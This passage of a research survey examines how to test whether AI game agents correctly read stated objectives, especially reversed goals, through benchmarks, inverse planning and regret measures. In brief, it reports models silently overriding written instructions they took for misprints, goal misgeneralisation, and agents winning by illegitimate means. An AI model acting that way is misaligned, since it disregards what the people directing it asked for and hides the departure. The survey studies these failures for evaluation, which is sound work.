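None of the three new games reverses a familiar goal, so they test whether a model can adopt a new objective more than whether it can drop an old one. The best recent evidence on reversed goals comes from Nim in PlyBench, where the player who takes the last stone loses. Six of the nine models clearly had the goal right, but this version of Nim is well known, so they could just as easily have recalled the goal as read it in the rules.

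### Rewriting the winning condition during play

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the player can change the winning condition during a level. The rules are written in word blocks, such as FLAG IS WIN, and apply only while the blocks are lined up. Pushing a block out of line cancels a rule, and pushing blocks into line can create one. The player wins when the object they control touches an object that "is WIN", or when the object they control "is WIN" itself.

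An agent has to reread the text blocks after each push to know the current goal. Formally, though, the objective never changes, because a GDL author could write one fixed goal rule and treat the arrangement of the blocks as part of the position.

van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, gave six models 14 fairly simple levels. The models wrote out a solution instead of playing, and the researchers checked by hand how each one described the level, the problem, the solution and the moves. GPT-4o did best but was still unreliable, and it suggested breaking rules whose blocks it couldn't reach. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and the others were weaker, so the scores indicate little about current agents.

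The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In two levels, the board had no flag and the player had to make one, but most of the models saw the rule FLAG IS WIN and assumed that a flag was already there. The rule means only that touching a flag wins, if there is one. Some of the smaller models even treated "WIN" as an object to reach.

van Wetten and colleagues connect these errors to the philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "The flag is red" uses the word "flag" to talk about a flag, whereas "'flag' has four letters" mentions the word itself. In Baba Is You, a block with FLAG on it is a thing to push around, like a crate, but in the right place it also becomes part of a working rule. The models often failed to keep the word, the object and the rule apart. Training two of the smaller models on material about the game improved their descriptions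 of the levels but didn't clearly improve their solutions.

In one exception, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognized that it could build the winning condition. In a level with lava, it proposed cancelling the rule that made the player's character melt, making the lava melt instead, and then forming BABA IS WIN. That rule wins the level immediately because the player controls Baba.

### When the goal is clear and the rules are strange

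Familiar expectations can also mislead a player about how to reach a goal. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover, some of them deliberately contrary to common sense. In one, the player wants a promotion, and stealing a colleague's lunch helps while hard work doesn't. The agents know the goal and the available actions from the start, and they play each game five or ten times.

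Scores run roughly from 0 to 100, with 100 set at the best known or estimated result for each game. With the same software for running agents, the best score in a run, averaged over the games, was 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 improved from 74.5 to 81.8 with different software, so these scores depend partly on the software.

Since the goal is given, a low score here can come from bad planning rather than from misreading the goal. In the logs of a game about running a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests had to stay apart, but it filled the rooms without thinking ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep. In the next attempt it kept suitable rooms free.

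Agents also formed new habits during the games. In one run of a game about feeding a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the menu changed and the king sometimes rejected the dish. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out which properties mattered. An agent that remembers which action worked but not why will struggle when the game changes.

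### Steady answers and correct changes

A reversed-goal test measures an agent's sensitivity rate, which is how often its answer changes correctly when the objective changes. Rewording can't measure this, so the sensitivity rate complements the invariance rate, which measures how steady the agent's answers are under rewording.

Suppose two agents look at finished tic-tac-toe boards that contain a line and judge whether X won. The first ignores the rules it receives and always applies the usual goal. The second reads the rules each time but gets 10% of its answers wrong at random.

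| | Invariance rate | Sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plays from memory | 100% | 0% |
| Reads, with 10% errors | 82% | 81% |

(The second agent gives matching answers to two wordings if it is right both times or wrong both times, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. To change its answer correctly it has to be right both times, which is 0.9² = 0.81.)

A test that only reworded the rules would rank the agent that doesn't read them above the one that does. An agent that corrects its instructions without saying so, as models did with the game farmers, would have a similar advantage. It could treat "three in a row loses" as a misprint and still look perfectly consistent.

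An agent can also do well on a simple reversed-goal test and badly on rewording. For example, an agent that flips the usual goal whenever it sees the word "loses" would handle "a player who gets three in a row loses" correctly. But it would also flip the goal for "a player whose opponent gets three in a row loses", which is just a rewording of the ordinary rule. Agents that read accurately but reason poorly in unfamiliar terms could show a milder version of the same pattern.

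### People have habits too

One objection is that people would fail these tests too. A chess player trying suicide chess for the first time will probably protect a piece by reflex, and few would conclude that the player can't understand written rules.

It is fair to ask how people do on these games, but benchmark papers don't always report it. Mishra and colleagues describe their games as trivial for humans but give no human scores, and many adults would struggle with the lettered cubes. Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game. They report that the top human players beat the agents, with an average score of 84.3, but that figure counts only the highest scorer in each game. The average over all the students was 43.6, far below the leading models. So most people don't adapt especially well either when common sense is a poor guide, though these games measure learning over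 several attempts rather than habit itself.

The objection is strongest against conclusions drawn from moves alone. A person who completes a line in reverse tic-tac-toe often notices the mistake at once and could have stated the rule correctly beforehand. That person hasn't misread the objective by the definition used here, and neither has an agent in the same situation.

An agent's failure to follow a reversed rule is still worrying even if a hurried person might have made the same mistake, because someone who gives an agent an unusual instruction needs to know whether it will follow that instruction or the usual one. The excuse also fits some failures better than others. People usually slip when playing quickly, whereas many of these models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they move. If an agent has had that much time, with the reversed rule in front of it, and still takes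 the top right square, describing the mistake as habit does not excuse it.

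## Telling a misread goal from poor play

An agent that completes a line in reverse tic-tac-toe may think that lines win, or it may know that lines lose but have overlooked two marks already on the board. It loses either way, so the result doesn't show which mistake it made. To find out, researchers can question the agent, check its working, ask it to judge a whole game, or analyse its moves.

### What results leave open

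A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the agent. The three models won every Connect Four game against a random player and none against a tree search, although they were given the same rules both times. Wins can also hide a misreading, since an agent that doesn't count diagonals as wins can still beat a weak opponent with rows and columns.

Watching an agent play doesn't always show whether it misread the goal or played poorly. In one maze game described in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026), agents often walked straight towards the final tile without collecting the keys or unlocking the doors on the way. The paper concludes that they could identify the main win condition but had trouble combining several objectives. But an agent that thought the final tile was the whole objective would have taken the same route.

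Legal play also does not show what a player is trying to do. Jain and Kumar found that DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku both followed the rules of Ludo almost perfectly but adopted opposite strategies.

### Asking the agent

The simplest approach is to ask the agent to state the goal, score a finished position, or say who won. Judging a finished position requires no planning, and a rule interpreter can supply the correct answer. Stating the goal is the weakest of these tests because the agent can copy it from the written rules.

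Pham and colleagues used their simulated race between AI companies to measure how far apart these abilities can be. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and pays more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. When the race ends, the leader wins a prize of 100 but may suffer a setback that wipes out the prize and all its earlier earnings. The setback is more likely the more often the leader chose unsafe development. The company behind keeps what it has earned.

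Before interpreting anyone's strategy, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 41 questions about the game in various forms and collected 685 answers:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

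Scoring a finished race comes closest to testing whether the model understood the objective, and the model got nearly half of those answers wrong despite its near-perfect recall of the rules. Some of the errors were probably arithmetic, since accuracy across all the tasks rose from 52.1% to 75.6% when the prompt included a verified calculation. Rephrasing a question also changed whether the answer was correct in 3 of 41 pairs, two of them about final scores.

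Only this one model took the comprehension test. For other models, Pham and colleagues report how often they chose unsafe development. These are the rates for five of them at three levels of maximum setback risk:

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
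| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe development 54% of the time and human players 56%. That similarity is no evidence that the model understood the game, because choosing at random would give a similar rate. How a model's choices change as the risk rises is more informative. The Gemini models became more careful, and Claude Opus 5 went from choosing unsafe development almost always at the lowest risk level to almost never at the highest. A model might well change its choices this way because it understood the penalty, but it could also simply become cautious whenever the stated risk is high.

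In a separate pilot, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game through several stories. Six of the stories changed how Qwen played, compared with a plain abstract version, when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Which letter means safe should make no difference, but the researchers call the result confounded because they alternated the meanings between repetitions instead of testing both under matched conditions. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, with 17.2% accuracy at scoring finished races and 12.5% at updating the state, so its choices are very weak evidence of which outcome it preferred.

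Wrong answers can also understate what a model has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied open models playing games with hidden information. The models' internal representations of the hidden facts were substantially more accurate than what the models reported when asked, but had only a weak influence on their moves. The study covered the state of the game, not the goal, but the same gaps could affect questions about who has won. An agent that answers correctly can apply the goal when asked about it, but may not do so when it chooses a move.

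### Checking the working

Another method is to ask the agent smaller questions leading up to each move. Lin, Roberts and colleagues did this in *GAMEBoT* (2025) with 17 models and eight games, including tic-tac-toe, Othello, Pong and Texas hold'em. They broke each decision into two or three subproblems and wrote programs to compute the correct answers. In Surround, where each player steers a growing line and tries to make the other crash, a model had to read the squares next to it, list its available moves, and say whether each one led to a path with at least ten empty squares.

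Each pair of models played 20 matches of every game. The match scores below run from −1 (lost every match) to 1 (won every match) in most games, and the subproblem scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | Game | Matches | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All eight | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All eight | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All eight | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Connect Four | 0.45 | 0.18 |
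| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pong | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Texas hold'em | −0.23 | 0.47 |

These models are old, but the cases in which the two scores disagree are still instructive. In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted almost perfectly where the ball would arrive, but it kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball despite the prompt's instruction to use the corner. Because the game skipped frames, the paddle sometimes couldn't be centred exactly, so it wobbled around the right spot and missed. In Texas hold'em, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet heavily and lost all its chips. Neither model seems to have misread the goal. GPT-4o had the best Connect Four results of all the models but got most of the subproblems wrong, so a model can also win despite faulty reasoning.

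A model can recognise a winning line and still miss one because it doesn't check for it. Llama 3.1 70B did this while playing O in tic-tac-toe, when one open square would have completed a line for either side. With a general instruction to think step by step, it played elsewhere and explained that its move gave X no immediate chance to win. When prompted to check every row, column and diagonal, it found the square and won.

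This example also shows a drawback of the method, because the agent learns from the subproblems what to look for. Lin and colleagues' prompts included strategy from human experts, and GPT-4o with these prompts beat GPT-4o with a general prompt in 14 of 20 tic-tac-toe matches and drew one. An agent that does well with such guidance might not have thought of the same questions itself. The choice of subproblems also matters. None of the three in Surround requires the agent to say who has won, so an agent could answer them all perfectly and still have the goal backwards.

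*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to measure what a model can do, then checks whether the model uses those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models tested did not use their abilities fully. An agent can therefore understand a goal, have the skills to reach it, and still fall short because it doesn't apply those skills.

### Judging a game before playing it

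Asking an agent who should win a game it has never seen tests its reading of the rules as a whole. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. The variants changed the board, the number of pieces needed in a row or the directions that count, and in some, completing a row loses the game. More than 450 people judged the games without playing them, about 20 for each question about each game.

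People and models estimated the chance $d$ of a draw and the chance $p$ that the first player wins if there is no draw, assuming reasonable play. Together these give the first player's expected payoff, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

$$(1-d)(2p-1)$$

For 78 games, the researchers had an exact or estimated value for perfect play. The table shows how much of the variation in those values each set of estimates accounted for ($R^2$), and how often the estimates came within 0.5 of the right value:

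| Source of the estimates | $R^2$ | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | 0.38 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 | 64% |
| o1 | 0.50 | 72% |
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 | 57% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 | 91% |

A poor estimate isn't proof of a misread goal. A simulation of random players applied every goal rule exactly, yet its estimates were about as good as GPT-4's. Agreement with human judgements is also a doubtful standard, since those judgements came from people new to the games. GPT-5 was further from them than o3 was, but closer to perfect play.

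GPT-5's estimates also changed with reasoning effort. In one game on a 5×5 board, three in a row wins, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. GPT-5 put the first player's payoff at −0.63 with low effort, −0.21 with medium and 1.00 with high. The rules were the same each time, so most of the change probably came from how GPT-5 worked out their consequences.

The results for reverse tic-tac-toe are harder to interpret. GPT-5's estimate fell from 0.39 at low effort to 0.30 at medium and 0 at high, which is correct because good play leads to a draw. But ordinary tic-tac-toe is also a draw with good play, so a model that read the goal backwards could give the same answer. A better test would use a game whose value changes when the goal is reversed. One example is a game on a strip of three squares with a rule about two in a row. If two in a row wins, the first player takes the middle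 and wins on the next turn. If two in a row loses, the first player loses against good play, because taking the middle makes a pair unavoidable, and after an opening at one end the opponent takes the other end and leaves only the middle.

Written reasoning was available for some models. DeepSeek-R1 compared the game with others in 77% of its payoff estimates and simulated moves in only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made comparisons in 83% and simulated moves in 44%. Comparing a game with a familiar one is a sensible shortcut, but the model could also carry over the familiar game's goal.

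Collins and colleagues also asked how much fun each game would be. Reasoning models generally matched people's answers better than other models did, though more advanced reasoning models weren't consistently closer. These judgements are weak evidence about goal reading because the rules don't define fun, and two people who agree on how to win may still disagree about how fun the game is.

### Inferring the goal from moves

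Sometimes the only evidence is a record of play. Researchers can then ask which goal would make the moves most likely, a method called inverse planning. It assumes that players are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose good moves but sometimes choose worse ones. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the value of move $a$ in position $s$ to a player with goal $g$. The probability of the move is then

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

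The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the player picks good moves. At $\beta=0$ the player moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always picks the best move. After seeing the move, an observer updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid s,a)\propto P(a\mid s,g)\,P(g)$$

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses this pair of formulas to model how viewers guess the goals of animated characters, starting with every goal equally likely.

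Suppose an agent has five legal moves, one of which completes a line. Under the goal "a line wins" that move is worth 1, under "a line loses" it is worth −1, and the other four are worth 0 under both. With $\beta=3$, the probability of completing the line is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+4}\approx 0.834 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+4}\approx 0.0123$$

under the two goals. The ratio is about 68, so one completed line favours "a line wins" by 68 to 1. If the observer had thought the goals equally likely, "a line wins" now has a probability of 98.5%. If the observer had started at 100 to 1 against it, it would still have only about 40%. Leaving the line incomplete is weaker evidence and favours "a line loses" by about 6 to 1.

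The strength of the evidence depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Completes the line if "a line wins" | Completes the line if "a line loses" | Odds for "a line wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 40% | 8.4% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 83% | 1.2% | 68 to 1 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.17% | 579 to 1 |

One move by a weak player therefore reveals little, and an observer who assumes $\beta=3$ for a player at $\beta=1$ will be far too confident. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ can also lead the observer to a false conclusion. A player who moves at random will complete the line in about two of ten such positions. An observer who assumes $\beta=3$ would favour "a line loses" by about 340 to 1, and credit the player with reading a rule it had ignored. The observer can avoid this error by letting $\beta$ vary, because those ten moves are about 49 times more likely under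 random play than under "a line loses" with $\beta=3$.

Estimating $\beta$ doesn't account for an agent that repeats the same kind of mistake. As *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, this model of choice covers only unsystematic mistakes. Suppose an agent knows that completing a line loses but can't spot diagonals on a text board. If it completes three diagonals, the formula with $\beta=3$ gives odds of more than 300,000 to 1 in favor of the agent thinking that lines win.

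Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested a similar problem with human observers. In one scene, an agent in a maze wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. It used its only key on the first door instead of collecting two more, and got stuck. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The standard formula gave more probability to a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach, because it assumed that the agent had planned the whole route. A model that assumed the agent planned only a few steps ahead matched people's judgements in this scene, and its correlation with them over all 16 scenes was 0.87.

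More data won't help if the positions are uninformative. When no available move completes a line, both goals in the example make every move equally likely, and a thousand such positions leave the odds at 1 to 1. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove a related result for two-player games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In some of these games, even unlimited observations of the responses to one fixed strategy don't reveal enough about the responder's goal to play well against the responder. They address this by varying the strategy so that the responses become informative. A test of goal reading therefore needs diagnostic positions or an opponent that steers the game towards them.

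### Regret under rival goals

Regret is the value a move gives up compared with the best move available:

$$\max_{a'}Q_g(s,a')-Q_g(s,a)$$

It doesn't require a guess about $\beta$, and researchers can calculate it under the true goal and under any rival goal they suspect. In the diagnostic position from reverse tic-tac-toe, where X had three squares to choose from, the regrets on a scale of 0 to 100 are:

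| X's move | Under "a line wins" | Under "a line loses" |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 0 | 100 |
| Middle right | 100 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 100 | 100 |

Top right and bottom right would have the same win rate under the reversed rule, but only top right has no regret under the usual one. An agent that moves at random has an average regret of about 67 under both goals. So if an agent has high regret under the true goal but almost none under a rival goal over many positions, that is good evidence that it is pursuing the rival.

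Research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, uses the same contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learns to collect a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is moved, the agent still avoids obstacles but heads for the wrong spot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal and its behaviour fits some other goal instead, which excludes failures of skill.

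In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. When they moved the cheese, a mouse given standard training still went to the corner unless the cheese had been elsewhere in about 10% of its training mazes. It did well in the ordinary mazes and scored highly in the altered ones when judged on reaching the corner, so poor maze-solving didn't explain its failure to reach the cheese. These agents learned their goals from rewards, but the same comparison works for agents given written rules.

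Regret is only as reliable as the estimate of the best move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used regret to choose training mazes. In a harder game with keys and chests, calculating the best possible score exactly worked well, but when they used the best score the agent had ever achieved instead, one of their methods did worse than standard training. In chess or Othello, a weak search program could underestimate an agent's regret by missing the best move. Researchers also have to think of the right rival goal. For example, an agent that counts only rows might do badly under both "a line wins" and "a line loses" and look like a poor player.

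In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) studies a separate case, in which an agent understands the goal but reaches it by illegitimate means.

A clear pattern of regret shows which goal an agent is pursuing, but the agent may have read a different goal in the rules. An agent that lets its opponent win out of politeness would have low regret under the reversed goal, so researchers would still need to ask it to score the finished board to learn how it read the rules.

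## An evaluation suite for reading objectives

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that presents the same games in several wordings and with several goals, and tests whether agents can say who has won as well as choose moves. Most of the components exist in projects with other aims. Two recent benchmarks, gg-bench and GENSTRAT, already produce new games on demand, and their problems are a good guide to what else a suite for reading objectives would need.

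### A language model as game designer

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe gg-bench in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. They had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then a program for each, at a total cost of $1,162. They trained a conventional game-playing agent on each program by self-play. A language model under test receives the rulebook, the position and a list of legal moves, and plays 30 games against that agent.

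Only 126 games passed the filters. Verma and colleagues dropped games whose programs crashed too often, and games that ran past 100 moves or an hour and a half in a trial. They also saved four versions of each trained agent and kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version became the opponent, so every game has an opponent that can be beaten.

On gg-bench, GPT-4o won 9% of its games, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%. All three models are old, but the more lasting problem is that gg-bench doesn't distinguish losses caused by misreading the goal from losses caused by weak play.

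The filters also don't ensure that each program's goal matches its rulebook. Verma and colleagues found early on that programs often checked the win condition incorrectly, so games never ended. A limit of 100 moves catches that fault, but it doesn't catch a program that ends on time and gives the win to the wrong player. They checked ten of the 126 games against their rulebooks by hand, and all ten were correct. That is encouraging, but a sample of ten could look this good even if a fifth of the games were wrong.

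The surviving games probably have easier goals too. Combat games fell from 31.1% of the collection to 9.4%, while games about numbers rose from 20.3% to 36.7%. Verma and colleagues suspect that winning and losing are harder to describe and program in combat games. Letting o1 write the games and then compete in them also carries some risk, because o1 may well interpret an ambiguous rule the same way when playing as it did when programming the game.

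### Games assembled from parts

*GENSTRAT* avoids some of this by assembling card games from modules such as deals, bets, auctions and swaps. Each module comes with its own English text, so the program and the rulebook have the same source. In one game, the deck has eight cards and players may pay to peek at each other's hands. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

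The generator tried 12,351 random designs and accepted 2,000. It rejected a game if, for example, one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals under random play. The researchers picked 50 varied games from the accepted set and held a tournament of 40,412 matches among twelve models. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips a game above the average model, though the next three models were too close to distinguish from it. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips a game below the average.

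The researchers could also solve 27 of the games almost exactly, which let them calculate the regret of 66,306 decisions in 24 of those games. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret on 99.1% of its decisions. This would be very unlikely if it had misread how hands score, so it is good evidence that a strong model can read a long and unfamiliar rulebook correctly. The weakest models made a zero-regret choice 89% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 69% of the time in the hardest third. Some of their errors may have come from misreading the rules, but the tournament didn't include questions that would show which ones.

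In all 50 GENSTRAT games, the objective is to win chips. The rules for comparing hands vary, but a model can carry the main goal from one game to the next without reading it. GENSTRAT therefore does not test what a model would do if a rulebook gave the win to the player with fewer chips.

A suite for reading objectives could borrow a good deal from this work:

| Part | What exists | What would be new |
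|---|---|---|
| Supply of games | Generators in gg-bench and GENSTRAT | A generator that varies the goal as freely as the other rules |
| Changed goals | The 121 variants used by Collins and colleagues; "suicide" files in GDL | The same goal changes in every wording |
| Changed wordings | Renamed GDL, translated games, tic-tac-toe in disguise | All of these for one game, with matched questions |
| Checks on the text | GENSTRAT's audit and rebuild | Deliberate errors in the goal |
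| Answer key | Rule interpreters | None needed |
| Scores | Consistency rates, win rates, regret | Invariance, sensitivity and goal accuracy from the same items |

### One game in eighteen versions

A grammar, in the sense that matters here, is a set of choices that combine into a sentence. The variants that Collins and colleagues used look much like the output of one, and some even set unequal goals, such as three in a row for the first player and two for the second. Here is a very small grammar for goals:

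```
goal     -> The first player to hold two squares that are RELATION RESULT.
relation -> next to each other | not next to each other
result   -> wins | loses
```

It produces four goals. More shapes, larger numbers and separate goals for each player would soon produce thousands.

Take a board of four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4, on which X and O take turns to mark a blank square. If the board fills up and nobody has a pair of the right kind, each player scores 50. In GDL, these rules settle the result:

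```
pair(P)     :- role(P), beside(N,M), true(cell(N,P)), true(cell(M,P)).
terminal    :- pair(P).
terminal    :- not open.
goal(P,100) :- pair(P).
goal(P,0)   :- role(P), pair(Q), distinct(P,Q).
goal(P,50)  :- role(P), not pair(x), not pair(o).
open        :- true(cell(N,b)).
```

beside(1,2).  beside(2,3).  beside(3,4).
apart(1,3).   apart(1,4).   apart(2,4).
```

To reverse the goal, an author swaps the 100 and the 0. To alter it, the author replaces `beside` with `apart` in the first rule. With six wordings and three goals, the game has eighteen versions:

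| Wording | Original | Reversed | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | `pair` uses `beside`; `goal(P,100) :- pair(P)` | `pair` uses `beside`; `goal(P,0) :- pair(P)` | `pair` uses `apart`; `goal(P,100) :- pair(P)` |
| Renamed | `vumo` uses `tirk`; `goal(P,100) :- vumo(P)` | `vumo` uses `tirk`; `goal(P,0) :- vumo(P)` | `vumo` uses `selb`; `goal(P,100) :- vumo(P)` |
| Plain English | The first player to hold two squares that are next to each other wins. | The first player to hold two squares that are next to each other loses. | The first player to hold two squares that are not next to each other wins. |
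| Paraphrase | A player loses as soon as the opponent holds two neighbouring squares. | A player wins as soon as the opponent holds two neighbouring squares. | A player loses as soon as the opponent holds two squares that aren't neighbours. |
| German | Wer zuerst zwei benachbarte Felder besitzt, gewinnt. | Wer zuerst zwei benachbarte Felder besitzt, verliert. | Wer zuerst zwei nicht benachbarte Felder besitzt, gewinnt. |
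| Story | The first baker with two stalls side by side gets the town's prize. | The first baker with two stalls side by side must leave the town's prize to the other. | The first baker with two stalls that aren't side by side gets the town's prize. |

(In the story, two bakers take turns to rent one of four market stalls in a row, and they share the prize if neither gets the right kind of pair.)

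The paraphrase uses "loses" for the original goal and "wins" for the reversed one, so an agent that merely reacts to those words will get both wrong.

Eighteen texts need only three answer keys, because the wording doesn't affect the answers. A dot marks a blank square:

| Question | Original | Reversed | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has won on `X X . O`? | X | O | Nobody yet |
| Where should X open? | 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1 or 4 |
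| X to move on `X . . O` | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| X to move on `X O . .` | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The question about `X X . O` has a different answer for each goal and requires no planning. The moves distinguish the goals less clearly, because the best square is often the same in the reversed and altered games.

The altered game is isomorphic to the original. If we list the squares in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the neighbours in that list are exactly the pairs that are not neighbours on the board. Playing either game well therefore takes the same amount of search. If an agent does worse with the altered goal, the reason can't be a harder game tree, though the agent might still find "not next to each other" harder to apply. The reversed game isn't matched in this way, because good play leads to a draw, while in the other two games it leads to a win for X.

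A four-square board is too small to challenge a strong model. A real suite would use this size to check that an agent can follow the format, then move to larger boards where a program can still calculate the best moves.

### Checking the text before testing the agent

Generated rulebooks contain mistakes even when the text and the program are built from the same parts. GENSTRAT reports wording defects in 34 of its 50 rulebooks, found when eight language-model auditors and the researchers compared every rulebook with the software. In 32, the text left out a detail that the program settled, such as whether a prize card was random. In 12, it misstated when certain hidden costs were paid.

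The researchers then tried a cheaper check. A model from another family rebuilt each game from its rulebook alone, and software compared the rebuilt game with the original. To see how well this worked, they planted changes in ten of the games:

| Planted change | Cases flagged |
|---|---|
| Remove a legal action | 20 of 20 |
| Charge a cost one step late | 20 of 20 |
| Update the opponent's visible chip count late | 20 of 20 |
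| Discard the newest card instead of the oldest | 6 of 8 |
| Reword the text, or split a simultaneous step in two (both harmless) | None |

The rebuild therefore caught 66 of the 68 harmful changes in that test without a false alarm. On the actual benchmark, however, it raised 82 flags that someone had to review, and most of them were caused by the rebuilding model's own errors.

None of those planted changes affects who wins, so the result of 66 out of 68 may not hold for errors in goals. A suite would have to include such errors, such as swapping the winner and the loser, deleting the rule for draws, or changing "next to" into "not next to". It should also compare the scores of every final board wherever possible, because random play can miss a rare ending. This is possible for the four-square game, which has only nine final boards under each of the three goals.

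The researchers tested whether the defects affected play. Clarifying the sentence about hidden costs in the 12 games changed no model's decisions, but clarifying a sentence about auctions changed one model's bids. The researchers also replayed 542 matches from the 34 affected games with corrected rules, and the models made the same decisions as before 84% to 94% of the time. When given an identical prompt again, these models repeat their answer only slightly more often, 88% to 97% of the time.

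The rule text in a suite for reading objectives must be more accurate than in a tournament, where both players read the same rules and the effects of any errors largely cancel out. A reading test compares the agent's answer with an answer key, so one wrong word in the goal can cause every correct reading to be marked wrong.

### Three scores from the same answers

For a question $q$ in wording $w$ with goal $k$, let $a_q(w,k)$ be the agent's answer and $c_q(k)$ the correct one. Goal accuracy is the share of answers that are correct:

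$$A=\text{share of all }(q,w,k)\text{ with } a_q(w,k)=c_q(k)$$

The invariance rate compares two wordings of the same goal:

$$I=\text{share of }(q,k,w\neq w')\text{ with } a_q(w,k)=a_q(w',k)$$

The sensitivity rate compares two goals in the same wording, and uses only questions whose correct answer differs between them:

$$S=\text{share of }(q,w,k\neq k')\text{ with } a_q(w,k)=c_q(k)\text{ and }a_q(w,k')=c_q(k')$$

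These work best for questions with one right answer, such as who has won. Regret is a better measure for moves, because several moves can be equally good.

Suppose three agents look at `X X . O` in plain English and in the paraphrase, with the original and reversed goals:

| Agent | Invariance | Sensitivity | Goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the goal and assumes that pairs win | 100% | 0% | 50% |
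| Assumes that pairs win unless it sees "loses" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Invariance alone doesn't show that the first agent is faulty, just as it didn't for the agent that played tic-tac-toe from memory. Goal accuracy shows that both agents are faulty but gives them the same score, although one needs to start reading the rules and the other needs to read them more carefully.

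### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

An invariance rate of 90% does not indicate a weakness if the agent gives the same answer to an identical prompt only 90% of the time. The suite should therefore ask every question at least twice in the same wording. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of comparison a null test. He studies whether further training changes a model's behaviour, but the same reasoning applies here. Two samples from one unchanged model should not differ on average, and the spread between them shows how much apparent change is noise.

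The correction is simple. Suppose an agent gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$ in one wording and $p'_j$ in another. It repeats itself at rates $R=\sum_j p_j^2$ and $R'=\sum_j p_j'^2$, and its answers match across the two wordings at the rate $I=\sum_j p_jp'_j$. Then

$$\frac{R+R'}{2}-I=\frac12\sum_j(p_j-p'_j)^2$$

The result is zero if the wording makes no difference, even if the agent is erratic. If an agent has a repeat rate of 92% and an invariance rate of 90%, changes in wording account for two of its ten percentage points of inconsistency. The other eight come from variation that occurs even when the wording stays the same.

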